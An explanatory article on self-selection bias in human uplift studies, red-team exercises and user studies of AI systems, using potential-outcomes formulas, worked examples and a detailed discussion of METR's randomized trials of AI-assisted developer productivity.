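# Self-selection bias in human uplift studies and red-teaming of AI systems

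## How uplift studies, red-team exercises and user studies work

A human uplift study measures how access to an AI system changes what people can do, compared with working without it. In a red-team exercise, an organized group tries to make an AI system behave in harmful or forbidden ways so that its developer can find its weaknesses. Companies and governments use both to judge a system's risks, and researchers also use uplift studies to measure effects on productivity. In both, participants choose whether to take part, on which tasks and for how long. These choices can cause self-selection bias, a gap between the result and what is true of the people it is meant to describe.

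Most uplift studies assign AI access at random, which removes selection bias from the comparison between the groups inside a trial. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) states this as a theorem. The theorem does not cover how people came to be in the trial, and *Randomization does not imply unconfoundedness* (2021) criticizes much of the literature on cause and effect for treating these two issues as one.

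*Misunderstandings between experimentalists and observationalists about causal inference* (Imai, King and Stuart, 2008) discusses a trial in which the US National Institutes of Health randomly assigned 237 women with breast cancer to mastectomy or breast-conserving treatment. The women were not randomly selected for the trial, since all of them had agreed to take part and were able to travel to the institutes for follow-up visits. A later check against the records of about 5,000 patients in ordinary care agreed with the trial's result, so a self-selected sample need not give a wrong answer. But the trial's own data could not have shown that its result would hold for patients in ordinary care.

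### What participants do and what the result is for

In a typical uplift study, researchers recruit people, set them a task, and randomly assign them to work with an AI system or, in the control group, without it. They score everyone's work the same way and compare the groups. The control group usually keeps some ordinary tools. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running such studies on large language models. Some had restricted their control groups to basic internet search, while others had provided human experts or alternative software. The measured effect is always relative to the tools and help the control group has. A coding assistant will look better if the control group uses a bare text editor than if it uses an editor with good autocomplete.

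*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding a condition in which the AI system attempts the task alone. Without this condition, researchers cannot tell whether the person contributed anything or just passed along the system's answer.

The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomized trials. The median study had 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. Most of the researchers recruited whoever they could reach through partner organizations, social media or direct contact.

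How a result is used depends on the task. If the task stands in for a step towards a biological weapon or a cyberattack, the result helps a developer decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. Vaccaro and colleagues cite commitments by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to track AI assistance with such steps. Researchers cannot ask anyone to build a real weapon, so they use safer proxy tasks, which adds further doubt about how far the result generalizes. If the task is everyday programming or legal work, the result is used to support a claim about productivity.

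Red-teamers, by contrast, write prompts and try tricks until the system does something it should not, and the organizers count or describe the failures. The participants may be the developer's own staff, outside specialists or members of the public at a large event. Developers summarize the findings in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model, and the findings inform judgements of misuse risk. Vaccaro and colleagues object that these exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, without establishing whether anyone could act on it, and that the reports rarely include a baseline of what motivated people could do with a web search. Both objections are fair if the question is how much the system helps an attacker, but a single success by any participant is enough to show that a weakness exists.

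The term "user study" covers a looser set of methods. Researchers watch people use a system, survey them or analyse logs of their use. Human–computer interaction researchers have done this for decades, almost always for harmless purposes such as writing help or support for medical decisions. Some user studies are controlled experiments. Many others compare people who already use a tool with people who do not, to guide product design or support a claim about productivity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for this kind of research, points out that early adopters tend to be more skilled or more motivated than other people. Their better results may therefore owe little to the tool. Logs and surveys can show that AI use is associated with good performance, but this does not establish that AI use causes it.

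### The dispute over the word "uplift"

AI access can improve performance, leave it unchanged or make it worse, but the name "uplift study" implies an improvement. Paskov and colleagues call the name a misnomer in a footnote, but keep it because policy circles have more or less settled on it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends replacing it with a plain description of the trial that states the AI system, the outcome, the people and the comparison.

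That paper also documents how widely uses of "uplift" differ. By its account, the research organization RAND has used the word for any gain in human performance from AI access, while the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, has used it for help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks. Anthropic used it mainly in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and gave no methodological definition. OpenAI rarely used the word, and when it did, it meant the change in performance from one model version to another, not a change in human performance. "Uplift modelling" is an unrelated technique for predicting which individuals will respond most to a treatment.

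The definition of uplift affects whom researchers recruit. Those who take it to mean any gain in performance will want to study workers, while those who take it to mean a gain for attackers will want to study attackers or the nearest available substitute. Their studies could produce different results for the same AI system. The neutral term for the quantity is the treatment effect, which is the difference between a person's outcome with AI access and the same person's outcome without it, and can be negative.

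### Potential outcomes and random assignment

A treatment effect is the difference between a person's two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, but an observer sees at most one of them. For example, a person who does a week's work with AI cannot also do that same week's work without it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

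Suppose, though, that both were visible. The table shows four imaginary programmers and the number of tasks each would finish in a week.

| Person | Without AI | With AI | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Ben | 8 | 10 | +2 |
| Chloe | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Dev | 7 | 5 | −2 |
| Average | 7.5 | 8.5 | +1 |

AI helps Ana a lot, does nothing for Chloe and slows Dev down. The average treatment effect is one extra task a week. In a real study, we would see only half of the individual outcomes, because each programmer works either with AI or without it.

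Holland describes a statistical way round the problem, which is to give up on the individual and estimate the average. Write Y(1) for a person's outcome with AI, Y(0) for the outcome without it, and E for the average over a population. Then

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

The left side needs both outcomes for every person. The right side needs only two averages, and different people can supply them.

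The estimated effect depends heavily on who is in each group. If the four programmers choose for themselves, Ana and Ben will probably use AI, because it helps them, and Chloe and Dev will work without it. The AI users then average 10 tasks and the others 8, so the apparent effect is +2, twice the true effect. If the two AI users are instead chosen at random, the six possible pairs give estimates of +2, +2, −1, +3, 0 and 0. A single estimate can be far from the true effect, but the six average exactly +1, which is the true effect, and estimates vary less in a larger trial.

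Now suppose that only Ana and Ben sign up for the trial. A coin decides which of them gets AI. If it is Ana, the comparison is her 10 against Ben's 8, or +2. If it is Ben, the comparison is his 10 against Ana's 6, or +4. These average +3, which is exactly right for Ana and Ben and three times too large for the four programmers together. Recruiting a thousand people like Ana and a thousand like Ben would not help. It would make the estimate settle more firmly on +3. (If Chloe and Dev had been the ones to sign up, the error would have run the other way.)

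### Validity, target population and estimand

A study has internal validity if it gives the right causal answer for the people who were in it, and external validity if that answer also holds for other people, tasks and settings. The trial of Ana and Ben is internally valid, but it lacks external validity as a study of all four programmers.

Whether that failure matters depends on the target population, meaning the people the result is supposed to describe. If the researchers only wanted to know about enthusiasts like Ana and Ben, then +3 is the correct answer and there is no bias. Imai and colleagues note that the error from sample selection disappears if researchers redefine the population of interest to match the sample. Doing so is legitimate, but it seldom helps someone who has to make a decision. An employer wants to know about the whole workforce, and a government wants to know about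 would-be attackers, who do not answer recruitment advertisements.

The target population is one part of the estimand, the exact quantity a study is meant to estimate. The estimand also specifies the outcome, the comparison and the scale. Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring uplift as a ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of completing a laboratory procedure from 1% to 5%, and a trained biologist's from 20% to 60%. The novice has a ratio of 5 and the biologist a ratio of 3, but the novice gains only 4 percentage points while the biologist gains 40. If a larger share of the volunteers are novices, the measured uplift therefore rises as a ratio and falls as a difference. If a person could not do the task at all without AI, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning sign of a new capability.

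The effect a study estimates also depends on when the study is run. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse how well users perform with AI today and how well they would perform a few years after a model's release, once they have had practice. A trial run now estimates current performance, but safety decisions often depend on how well users would perform later.

### Where choice enters

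*Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) divides entry into a trial into three stages: meeting the eligibility criteria, being invited by the researchers, and accepting. Ana's route has more stages, and Dev could have dropped out at any of them.

Ana first sees an advertisement in an online group for programmers who like AI tools. Dev does not read that group. She applies because the pay is reasonable and she is curious about the newest model. She then passes a screening test of her programming skill and experience with AI. The researchers set the pass mark, but Ana decides whether to complete the test. Next she accepts random assignment, which means agreeing to work without AI if she is assigned to that group. Some people refuse at this stage because they no longer want to work without AI, and others because they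 do not want to work with it. The statistical paper *Generalizing causal inferences from individuals in randomized trials to all trial-eligible individuals* (2017) counts people who decline randomization as part of the target population. Its method needs background data on them, which few recruiters keep.

All of this happens before randomization, so it shapes who is in the trial equally for the AI group and the control group. It therefore threatens external validity but not internal validity. *Generalizing causal inferences from randomized trials* (2019) adds that the invitation and the act of taking part can themselves change outcomes. Ana, for example, may work harder in a week when she knows her work is being measured.

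In some designs, participants list their tasks before the researchers randomize, so a preference for certain kinds of work affects both groups alike. But if participants choose tasks after learning that they have AI for the week, they may save up the jobs that AI does well. The two groups would then be doing different work, and the comparison would no longer be fair.

After randomization, participants still choose whether to follow their assignment. In a drug trial, the control group usually cannot get the drug, but a control participant in an AI trial can open a chatbot in another browser tab. Such non-compliance reduces the difference in AI use between the groups. Dropping the people who broke the rules can introduce bias, because they chose to break them and may differ from those who did not. The usual remedy is to estimate the intention-to-treat effect, which compares the groups as assigned,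 whether or not participants complied. This keeps the comparison fair, but it measures the effect of offering AI rather than the effect of using it.

Participants' last choice is whether to finish the study. The loss of participants or tasks is called attrition, and it does the most damage when the two groups lose different kinds of people. For example, a participant who learns that she is in the control group may lose interest and leave. If the control participants who find the tasks hardest drop out, a more skilled control group remains, so its average score rises and the measured advantage of AI shrinks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes this case but says that it inflates the apparent effect of AI. That would happen if the stronger control participants left instead, perhaps because they were tired of working without a tool they use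 every day.

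## What self-selection bias is and which way it pushes an estimate

Self-selection bias is easiest to put into a formula for the choice to take part. Let p be the share of the target population that takes part, V the average treatment effect among these volunteers, and N the average among everyone else. The average for the whole population, P, weights the two groups by size:

P = pV + (1 − p)N

A sound randomized trial estimates V. If someone reads the result as an estimate of P, the error is

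V − P = V − pV − (1 − p)N = (1 − p)(V − N)

The estimate is too high if volunteers gain more from AI than non-volunteers would, and too low if they gain less. Imai and colleagues derive the same expression with the opposite sign, because they subtract the estimate from the true value.

Suppose 30% of a company's programmers volunteer for a trial, and AI saves them 5% of their time but would save the other 70% of programmers 20%. If everyone takes equally long without AI, the whole company would save 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 20 = 15.5%. The trial's estimate is 5%, which is 10.5 percentage points too low. The formula gives the same answer, 0.7 × (5 − 20) = −10.5. If the volunteers saved 20% and the others saved 5%, the company would save 9.5% and the trial's estimate would be 10.5 points too high.

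Now suppose better pay brings in another 30% of the programmers, all of whom save 20%. The volunteers' average rises to 12.5%, and the error shrinks to 3 points.

Most trials enrol a tiny part of their target population. If p is the share enrolled, it is close to zero, and the error nearly equals the difference between participants and everyone else. We can also define p as the share who would join if invited, and N then covers only those who would refuse. The error V − P is the same under both definitions, as long as the people enrolled are typical of those who would join. The formula also works for tasks, with p as the share of their tasks that people submit to the study.

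A trial measures V but not N, so its data cannot show the size or even the direction of the error. METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI systems, wrote in lessons drawn from a biology trial that it was not yet known whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. Self-selection is one of several possible reasons for a gap between trial results and real-world effects.

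### Why unusual volunteers need not cause bias

We can also write the error as a covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Let S be 1 for a person who takes part and 0 for a person who does not, and let τ be a person's treatment effect. Then

Cov(S, τ) = E[Sτ] − E[S]E[τ] = pV − pP = p(V − P)

and dividing by p gives

V − P = Cov(S, τ) / p

Differences in skill or age between volunteers and non-volunteers do not by themselves bias the estimate. Suppose volunteers finish 12 tasks a week without AI and 14 with it, while non-volunteers finish 5 and 7. The volunteers are more productive, but both groups gain two tasks, so a trial of volunteers alone gives the correct average difference. *Using Auxiliary Data to Boost Precision in the Analysis of A/B Tests* (2023), a paper on experiments in online education, states more generally that an unrepresentative sample causes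 no error of this kind if the ways it is unrepresentative are unrelated to variation in the effect.

Volunteers can match the target population on every recorded characteristic and still gain more or less than other people. *A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias* (Andrews and Oster, 2017) discusses a Chinese firm that asked its staff to volunteer for an experiment on working from home. The experiment found large productivity gains. The volunteers differed from their colleagues in commuting time and gender, which the firm could record, and plausibly also in self-motivation, which it could not. If self-motivated people gain more from working at home, the experiment's estimate would be too high for the staff as a whole.

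Andrews and Oster split the bias into three parts. It grows with how much the trial and target populations differ overall, with how closely participation follows the treatment effect, and with how much the effect varies between people. When participation is simply yes or no, a similar split gives

V − P = r × s × √((1 − p)/p)

where r is the correlation between taking part and the effect, and s is the standard deviation of the effect in the target population. If 1% of people take part, the square root is about 10. A correlation of only 0.05 then produces an error of half a standard deviation, so a tendency too weak for most people to notice can matter a good deal.

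Researchers cannot safely estimate s from the trial itself. *Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) considers cases where some of the target population has no chance of entering the trial, and concludes that the variation among participants is at best a lower bound on the variation in the target population. Participants may all gain about the same amount because the trial attracted only one kind of person.

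### Differences and ratios can err in opposite directions

Suppose again that 30% of people volunteer, and that the outcome is now success or failure at a difficult task.

| Group | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers (30%) | 20% | 30% | +10 points | 1.5 |
| Non-volunteers (70%) | 2% | 8% | +6 points | 4 |
| Whole population | 7.4% | 14.6% | +7.2 points | 1.97 |

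A trial of the volunteers overstates the difference (10 points, when the true value is 7.2) but understates the ratio (1.5, when the true value is almost 2). Whether self-selection made this trial's estimate too high or too low therefore depends on whether the effect is measured as a difference or a ratio.

The formula for the error applies directly to differences, because the average difference in a population is the average of its members' differences. It does not apply directly to ratios because, as Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) point out in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, a ratio of averages is not the average of the ratios. Weighting the two groups' ratios by size would give 3.25, while the true ratio is 1.97. The non-volunteers have a high ratio but had few successes to begin with, so their ratio counts for less in the population's. The population's ratio still lies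 between those of the two groups, so the trial understates it whenever the volunteers' ratio is the lower one.

Colnet and colleagues give a medical example in which the ratio is the same for all patients but the difference is not. Drugs for high blood pressure cut the risk of stroke to 0.6 times its previous level in both low-risk and higher-risk patients. The reduction was 0.6 percentage points for low-risk patients, 8 points for higher-risk patients and 4.5 points overall. A trial that attracted only higher-risk patients would have found the right ratio but a difference nearly twice the overall figure. With the programmers who all gained two tasks a week, a study of volunteers would get the difference right but understate the ratio, which is 1.17 for volunteers and 1.4 for the rest.

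The right scale depends on the decision. A government that wants to know how many more people would succeed at a dangerous task needs the difference. Among 1,000 people like those in the table, 72 more would succeed with AI than without it, but the trial would lead the government to expect 100.

### Five problems that look similar

People often confuse self-selection into a trial with other problems that can distort its result, such as confounding, attrition, non-compliance, expectancy effects and screening by the researcher. Of these, random assignment removes only confounding. A reader can check whether self-selection is responsible for an error by treating the people who enrolled as the target population. Any error that remains must have a cause other than self-selection.

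Confounding arises when researchers compare people who chose to use AI with people who did not. Suppose the volunteers in the table are AI users and the non-volunteers are not. The users succeed 30% of the time and the non-users 2%, so AI appears to add 28 points. But AI raises the users' success rate by only 10 points, from 20% to 30%. The other 18 points are the difference between the users' 20% success rate without AI and the non-users' 2%. Randomly assigning volunteers to work with or without AI removes those 18 points, but the estimate is still 2.8 points higher than the population's average gain. To remove that difference too, researchers would have to draw participants at random from the target population and get them all to take part.

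Both errors are often called "selection bias", which causes much of the confusion. Economists commonly use the term for the error that comes from comparing users with non-users. *How to Assess the External Validity and Model Validity of Therapeutic Trials*, a guide for reviewers of medical research, separates "selection bias", which concerns who is in the study, from "allocation bias", which concerns who is in which group.

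Attrition happens after assignment and can bias the comparison between the groups even when AI has the same effect on everyone. Suppose half the volunteers are strong and succeed 40% of the time without AI, and half are weak and never succeed without it. AI adds 10 percentage points for both. If all the weak participants in the control group drop out and everyone in the AI group stays, the control group averages 40% and the AI group 30%, so AI appears to lower success by 10 points. If both groups lose the same kinds of people, the comparison stays fair but applies only to those who remained. Terminology is inconsistent here too. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a paper on rating AI outputs, calls non-random dropout "differential non-compliance".

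In ordinary non-compliance, participants stay in the study but don't follow their assigned condition. Suppose a quarter of the control group secretly use AI, and these people are typical of the volunteers. The control group's success rate rises from 20% to 22.5%, so the measured difference falls from 10 points to 7.5, which happens to be close to the true difference of 7.2 points in the whole population. *Using Auxiliary Data to Boost Precision in the Analysis of A/B Tests* notes that errors inside a trial and errors from an unrepresentative sample can partly cancel like this, but that it is hard to know when they do.

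Expectancy effects are changes in performance caused by what participants believe about the AI or the study. Drug trials limit them by giving the control group a placebo, but people generally know whether they are working with a chatbot. The same belief can cause two separate errors. It can affect who is in the trial, because an optimist may join expecting AI to help, and it can affect her score, because she may then work half-heartedly if she does not get it. Redefining the target population would remove only the first error.

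The same formula applies whether researchers screen people out or people choose not to take part. With screening, p is the share of the target population that both chooses to take part and passes the screen. Andrews and Oster use "participation decision" for both kinds of choice. The practical difference is that researchers can report their own selection rule. For example, researchers who study misuse by terrorists cannot recruit terrorists, so they must assume which characteristics matter and select people who have them. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations on chemical and biological risks, practitioners found it helpful to record participants' education, scientific background and experience with AI. These records do not remove the error, but they let readers judge the assumption.

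### When the prospect of random assignment changes who joins

Heckman (1991), in *Randomization and Social Policy Evaluation Revisited*, described how random assignment can itself cause self-selection. People who would accept a treatment may refuse to enter a lottery for it, which changes who is in the study. Heckman called the resulting error randomization bias.

Heckman's main example is a US government job-training programme. Normally, people applied and training centres chose among them. For the trial, the centres had to turn some suitable applicants away at random. Heckman expected this to discourage cautious people and those who needed to plan ahead. He also expected the centres to recruit more widely, since they needed enough people for a control group. The trial would then measure the effect of training on different people from the usual trainees. He showed that this does not bias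 the estimate of the average effect if training helps everyone equally, or if differences in how much it helps do not influence who joins, because in both cases the covariance between joining and the effect is zero.

There is strong evidence that random assignment puts people off. In one experiment, more than 90% of the training centres the organizers approached refused to take part. Of 228 centres contacted, 62% raised ethical or public-relations concerns about random assignment, and 48% worried that a control group would make it harder to meet their recruitment goals. To persuade centres to join, the organizers cut the chance of rejection from one in two to as little as one in six at some sites, and raised compensation sevenfold. In a medical study of children, 4% of parents refused to join the part without random assignment, but 34% of a subsample of the same parents refused to join a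 randomized part with equally unthreatening treatments.

These refusal rates do not show that the treatment would have affected the people who refused differently. A cirrhosis treatment trial that Heckman also cites comes a little closer to showing this. Patients who refused to take part died at a substantially higher rate than the control group, although both received the same care. The refusers therefore fared worse without the treatment, but it is unknown whether the treatment would have helped them more or less than it helped the participants.

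AI trials have a further difficulty because many participants risk losing a tool they already use every day, and the heaviest users would lose the most. Heckman's applicants, by contrast, risked not getting something new.

### Four hard cases

An enthusiast may join a trial because it offers a model she could not otherwise use. Her enthusiasm biases the estimate upwards only if enthusiasts gain more than other people. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) used programmers' predictions, made before random assignment, of how long each task would take with and without AI. AI saved an estimated 12% of the time on tasks where programmers expected it to save at least an hour, compared with 5% on other tasks. TFD deliberately picked a cut-off that gave a large difference and did not report the uncertainty.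 The comparison is also between tasks, so it does not show that enthusiastic people gain more than sceptical ones.

An AI enthusiast may stay out of a trial because she might have to work without AI. Her absence is still self-selection bias if her gain would have differed from the participants' average. This is Heckman's randomization bias, and it pushes the estimate down if people like her would have gained more than the participants did. METR (2026) judged that this had happened in its own trial of programmers. Enthusiasm for AI can therefore bias an estimate upwards when people join a trial to get access to AI, or downwards when they avoid one because they might lose that access.

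Participants who join only for the pay can still bias the estimate. A low fee mainly attracts people who would otherwise earn little, and these may be beginners, who may gain more or less from AI than experts do. In the formula, the bias depends only on whether joining is correlated with the effect, which a person's motive for joining does not determine. A higher fee can reduce the bias if it brings in people who would otherwise have stayed away, as it did with the programmers who saved 20% of their time.

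The last case is a researcher who takes part in their own study. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a randomized study in which five people reproduced the results of 20 scientific papers, with or without help from an AI agent, and found that the agent saved time. All five were coauthors of the study, so they were both self-selected and selected by the researchers, and they may be better at working with the agent than other scientists would be. The paper also acknowledges possible demand effects, meaning that participants may behave the way they think the study needs. The team published detailed logs of the sessions, so outsiders can look for signs of this. If the target population were just these five people, there would be no self-selection bias, but demand effects could still distort the result.

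## Developers who will not work without AI: the METR experiments

METR has run two randomized experiments on how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. During the second, enough developers stayed out of the study or kept tasks out of it that METR judged its estimate unreliable and began to redesign the study.

### The early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each developer listed tasks that needed doing anyway, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly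 used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

METR randomized tasks rather than people, so most differences in skill between developers cancel out. But to join, developers had to agree to do about half their tasks without AI.

METR recruited developers through professional networks and Reddit forums, and by contacting active contributors to popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. It paid $150 an hour. Fifty-one developers filled in an interest form, and METR chose about 20 who were available and had contributed a lot to their project. Several then left early, for reasons Becker and colleagues describe as unrelated to the study.

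Participants chose their own tasks, but METR asked them to split up anything longer than two hours. One developer said his tasks were typical of his work but "sampled from the small end". How this affected the result is unclear, because both AI and an expert working alone may do better on small, well-defined tasks.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had done so by 20%. The trial is now mainly of historical interest because it tested early-2025 tools on large, mature projects that the participants knew very well.

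Becker and colleagues considered whether heavy users of AI had avoided the trial because they did not want to work without it on half their tasks. No developer raised this during recruitment, but after the trial one participant said he would probably not join another for that reason.

### How to read METR's percentages

METR reports the change in completion time:

S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI disallowed] − 1

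A negative number means AI saves time. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI, +19% means it takes 119 minutes with AI, and −18% means it takes 82. METR calls the second case "a speedup of −18%", which can look like a slowdown but is an 18% saving in time. These percentages measure changes in time, which differ from changes in speed. Someone who finishes in 82 minutes instead of 100 is working 1.22 times as fast, and someone who works three times as fast has a change in time of −67%.

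S is an intention-to-treat effect, because developers could choose not to use AI when it was allowed. In the first trial's labelled screen recordings, they used no AI in 16% of the tasks where it was allowed. They used AI in 3 of the 54 recorded tasks where it was not allowed.

### The second experiment

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second METR experiment, which began in August 2025. It included 57 developers, ten from the first trial and 47 new ones, and covered more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. The new developers' projects were more varied and included smaller and less mature ones. By then many developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work through a whole task with little supervision. METR cut the pay to $50 an hour.

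| Group | Developers | Hourly pay | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither group's result establishes that AI saved time. The change from +19% to −18% also does not isolate how much the tools improved, because the participants, tasks and pay changed too. Six of the original 16 developers are missing from the second experiment, and the ten who returned chose to do so. METR thinks that AI probably did help developers more by early 2026 than a year before, but it bases this mainly on conversations with participants. It calls its own data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

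### Developers who declined

In an example of Heckman's randomization bias, an increased share of developers told METR they would not want to do half their work without AI, even though METR would pay them and they could choose the tasks.

METR believes that its estimate of the time saved is too low because it is missing the developers who are most optimistic about AI. It is less certain that optimists save more time. In the first trial, AI slowed developers with prior Cursor experience about as much as those without it. One developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience saved roughly 25% of his time. But after publication, a second developer told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and also had more than 50 hours. Including his tasks reduced the group's saving to about zero.

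Agents have changed how people work since then, and someone who has reorganized their work around several agents may well gain more than anyone in the first trial could. People who rely on AI may also lose some skill at working without it, which would increase the time AI saves them. So METR is probably right about the direction of this bias, but neither experiment measured the effect of AI on anyone who refused to take part.

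### Tasks that developers kept back

Developers who do join can still bias the results by choosing which tasks to submit. When METR surveyed participants, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. This is a share of developers, so someone who withheld one task in fifty counts as much as someone who withheld half. METR's impression is that the problem affects a minority of tasks.

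Developers submitted their tasks before the coin flip, so the comparison is still fair for the tasks they submitted, but it may be wrong for their work as a whole. One participant said he avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has one task like that and nine ordinary ones, which take 2 hours each without AI and 1.9 hours with it. If he submits only the ordinary tasks, AI appears to save 5% of his time. Across all ten tasks, AI would cut his total time from 38 hours to 19.1, a saving of about 50%. If he submitted all ten, METR's method would estimate a saving of about 24%, because it analyses the logarithm of the time, which gives the proportional change on each task equal weight however long the task is. Withholding one task in ten therefore reduces the estimate from about 24% to 5%, or from about 50% to 5% if the estimand is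 total hours.

The evidence for the direction of this bias is better than it is for developers who declined. In the first trial, developers' predictions were much too optimistic on average, but they were good at telling which tasks AI would help with most. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had predicted a saving of at least a third, and the slowdown shrank steadily as the predicted saving rose. TFD found a similar pattern in the second experiment, with estimated savings of 12% on tasks with large predicted gains and 5% on tasks with small ones. Tasks that developers kept back because they expected AI to save a lot of time probably had larger savings than the tasks they submitted.

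However, developers may have withheld some tasks only because doing them without AI would be unpleasant. A participant in the first trial said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and 69% of the developers kept using Cursor afterwards even though AI had slowed the group down. AI might save no more time on these withheld tasks than on any others.

### Tasks left unfinished

Some developers in the second experiment were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of his no-AI tasks. This attrition can bias the comparison even for the tasks that developers submitted.

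When developers give up on long tasks because they cannot use AI, the results most likely make AI look less useful than it is. Suppose half of all tasks take 2 hours without AI and half take 6, and AI saves 25% on each. The average time is then 4 hours without AI and 3 hours with it. If developers give up on half of the long tasks when they cannot use AI, the average for the finished no-AI tasks falls to 3.33 hours, and AI appears to save only 10%.

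METR's analysis adjusts for how long each developer expected a task to take without AI. This accounts for tasks the developer knew would be long, but not for tasks that turned out harder than expected, which people may be especially likely to abandon. In the first trial, developers deliberately dropped 24 tasks, 11 of them because they proved too hard.

The bias could also exaggerate the time AI saves. Developers might skip short, boring tasks when they cannot use AI, which would raise the average time without AI. The developer who finished no tasks without AI also complicates the estimate. As TFD understands METR's method, it does not give each developer a separate baseline, so this developer's times with AI would count towards the result with none of his own times without AI to compare them with. If he usually finishes sooner than he predicts, the estimate would wrongly include that difference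 as an effect of AI. An underestimate is more likely than an overestimate here, but the direction is less certain than for tasks that developers kept back. Trimming bounds could give a range for the effect, based on how many tasks are missing from each condition.

The first trial had much less of this problem. Developers had promised to finish every task, but failed to finish 7 without AI and 6 with it. Among developers who finished everything, tasks took 21% longer with AI, which was close to the main result.

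### Is the estimate a lower bound?

METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on how much time AI saves. This is reasonable as a judgement about selection, because all three kinds of selection probably push the estimate down, and there is some direct evidence of this for the tasks that developers kept back.

The interval for new developers runs from −15% to +9%, so the data are compatible with AI having made the submitted tasks somewhat slower. Knowing the direction of the bias does not reduce this statistical uncertainty, so the result does not show that AI saved these developers at least 4% of their time.

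METR also describes the estimate as a lower bound for "these developers", which leaves the target population vague. If the estimate covers only the 57 people who took part, only the missing tasks matter, but if it is meant to describe open-source developers in general, the developers who declined matter too.

The pay cut makes it harder to say why people stayed out. Because METR pays by the hour, a developer who takes longer without AI earns more. Someone who values their time at $100 an hour gains from those extra hours if METR pays $150, but loses if it pays $50. The cut would therefore have discouraged the people who expected to lose the most time without AI, which again leads to an underestimate of the time AI saves. It could also have driven away highly experienced developers with better-paid work. In the first trial, AI slowed people down more on the kinds of tasks they knew best, so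 losing these developers might make the estimated saving too large.

METR cut pay for everyone at once, while agents were spreading and it was recruiting from a wider range of projects, so nobody can separate the effects of these changes on selection. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason selection increased and that lower pay contributed. If pay mattered more than METR thinks, developers' refusals to work without AI are weaker evidence that AI has become more useful.

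Task time is also hard to measure for developers who run several agents at once. METR relies on developers to report how long each task took, and some said this was difficult because they worked on something else while an agent was busy. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes giving instructions, does another job while the agent runs for an hour, and then spends 20 minutes checking the result. The task took 90 minutes from start to finish but only 30 minutes of the developer's attention. If it would have taken 60 minutes without AI, using AI increased the time by 50% by the first measure and reduced it by 50% by the second. METR considered this less serious than the selection problems, but it could change the sign of the result for these developers, and it would remain even if everyone took part and submitted every task.

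Time savings can also differ from gains in the value of work. Some participants said they now attempted different kinds of task because agents did them well, and some said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions. In an analysis of task switching, METR (2026) argues that time savings on the tasks people did before AI tend to give a lower bound on its benefit, since people can also move towards work that AI does well. Savings on tasks that people do only because AI makes them quick can overstate the benefit, because those tasks were not worth doing before. METR's experiments probably include both kinds of task. The case for treating the results as a lower bound is therefore stronger for time saved than for the value of the work.

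### Why self-reports cannot fill the gap

Asking the missing developers how much time AI saves them would probably not produce reliable estimates. Some developers report very large savings, but participants in the first trial misjudged their own savings by 39 percentage points on average, even after weeks of using the tools on the same tasks.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, far more than either experiment measured. When METR asked instead about the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much with AI. METR's own employees, who know about the first trial, gave lower answers about value than any other group. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR could check public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated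 the gain.

The survey also has a self-selection problem, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. People who use AI more reported larger gains. If they were also more likely to respond, the median is too high for technical workers in general, even if every answer was accurate.

### An outside reanalysis

TFD used METR's published data from the second experiment to estimate that AI reduced the time developers spent on tasks by about 6% overall. In a model that let the effect vary between developers, the largest estimated reduction for any one developer was 25%.

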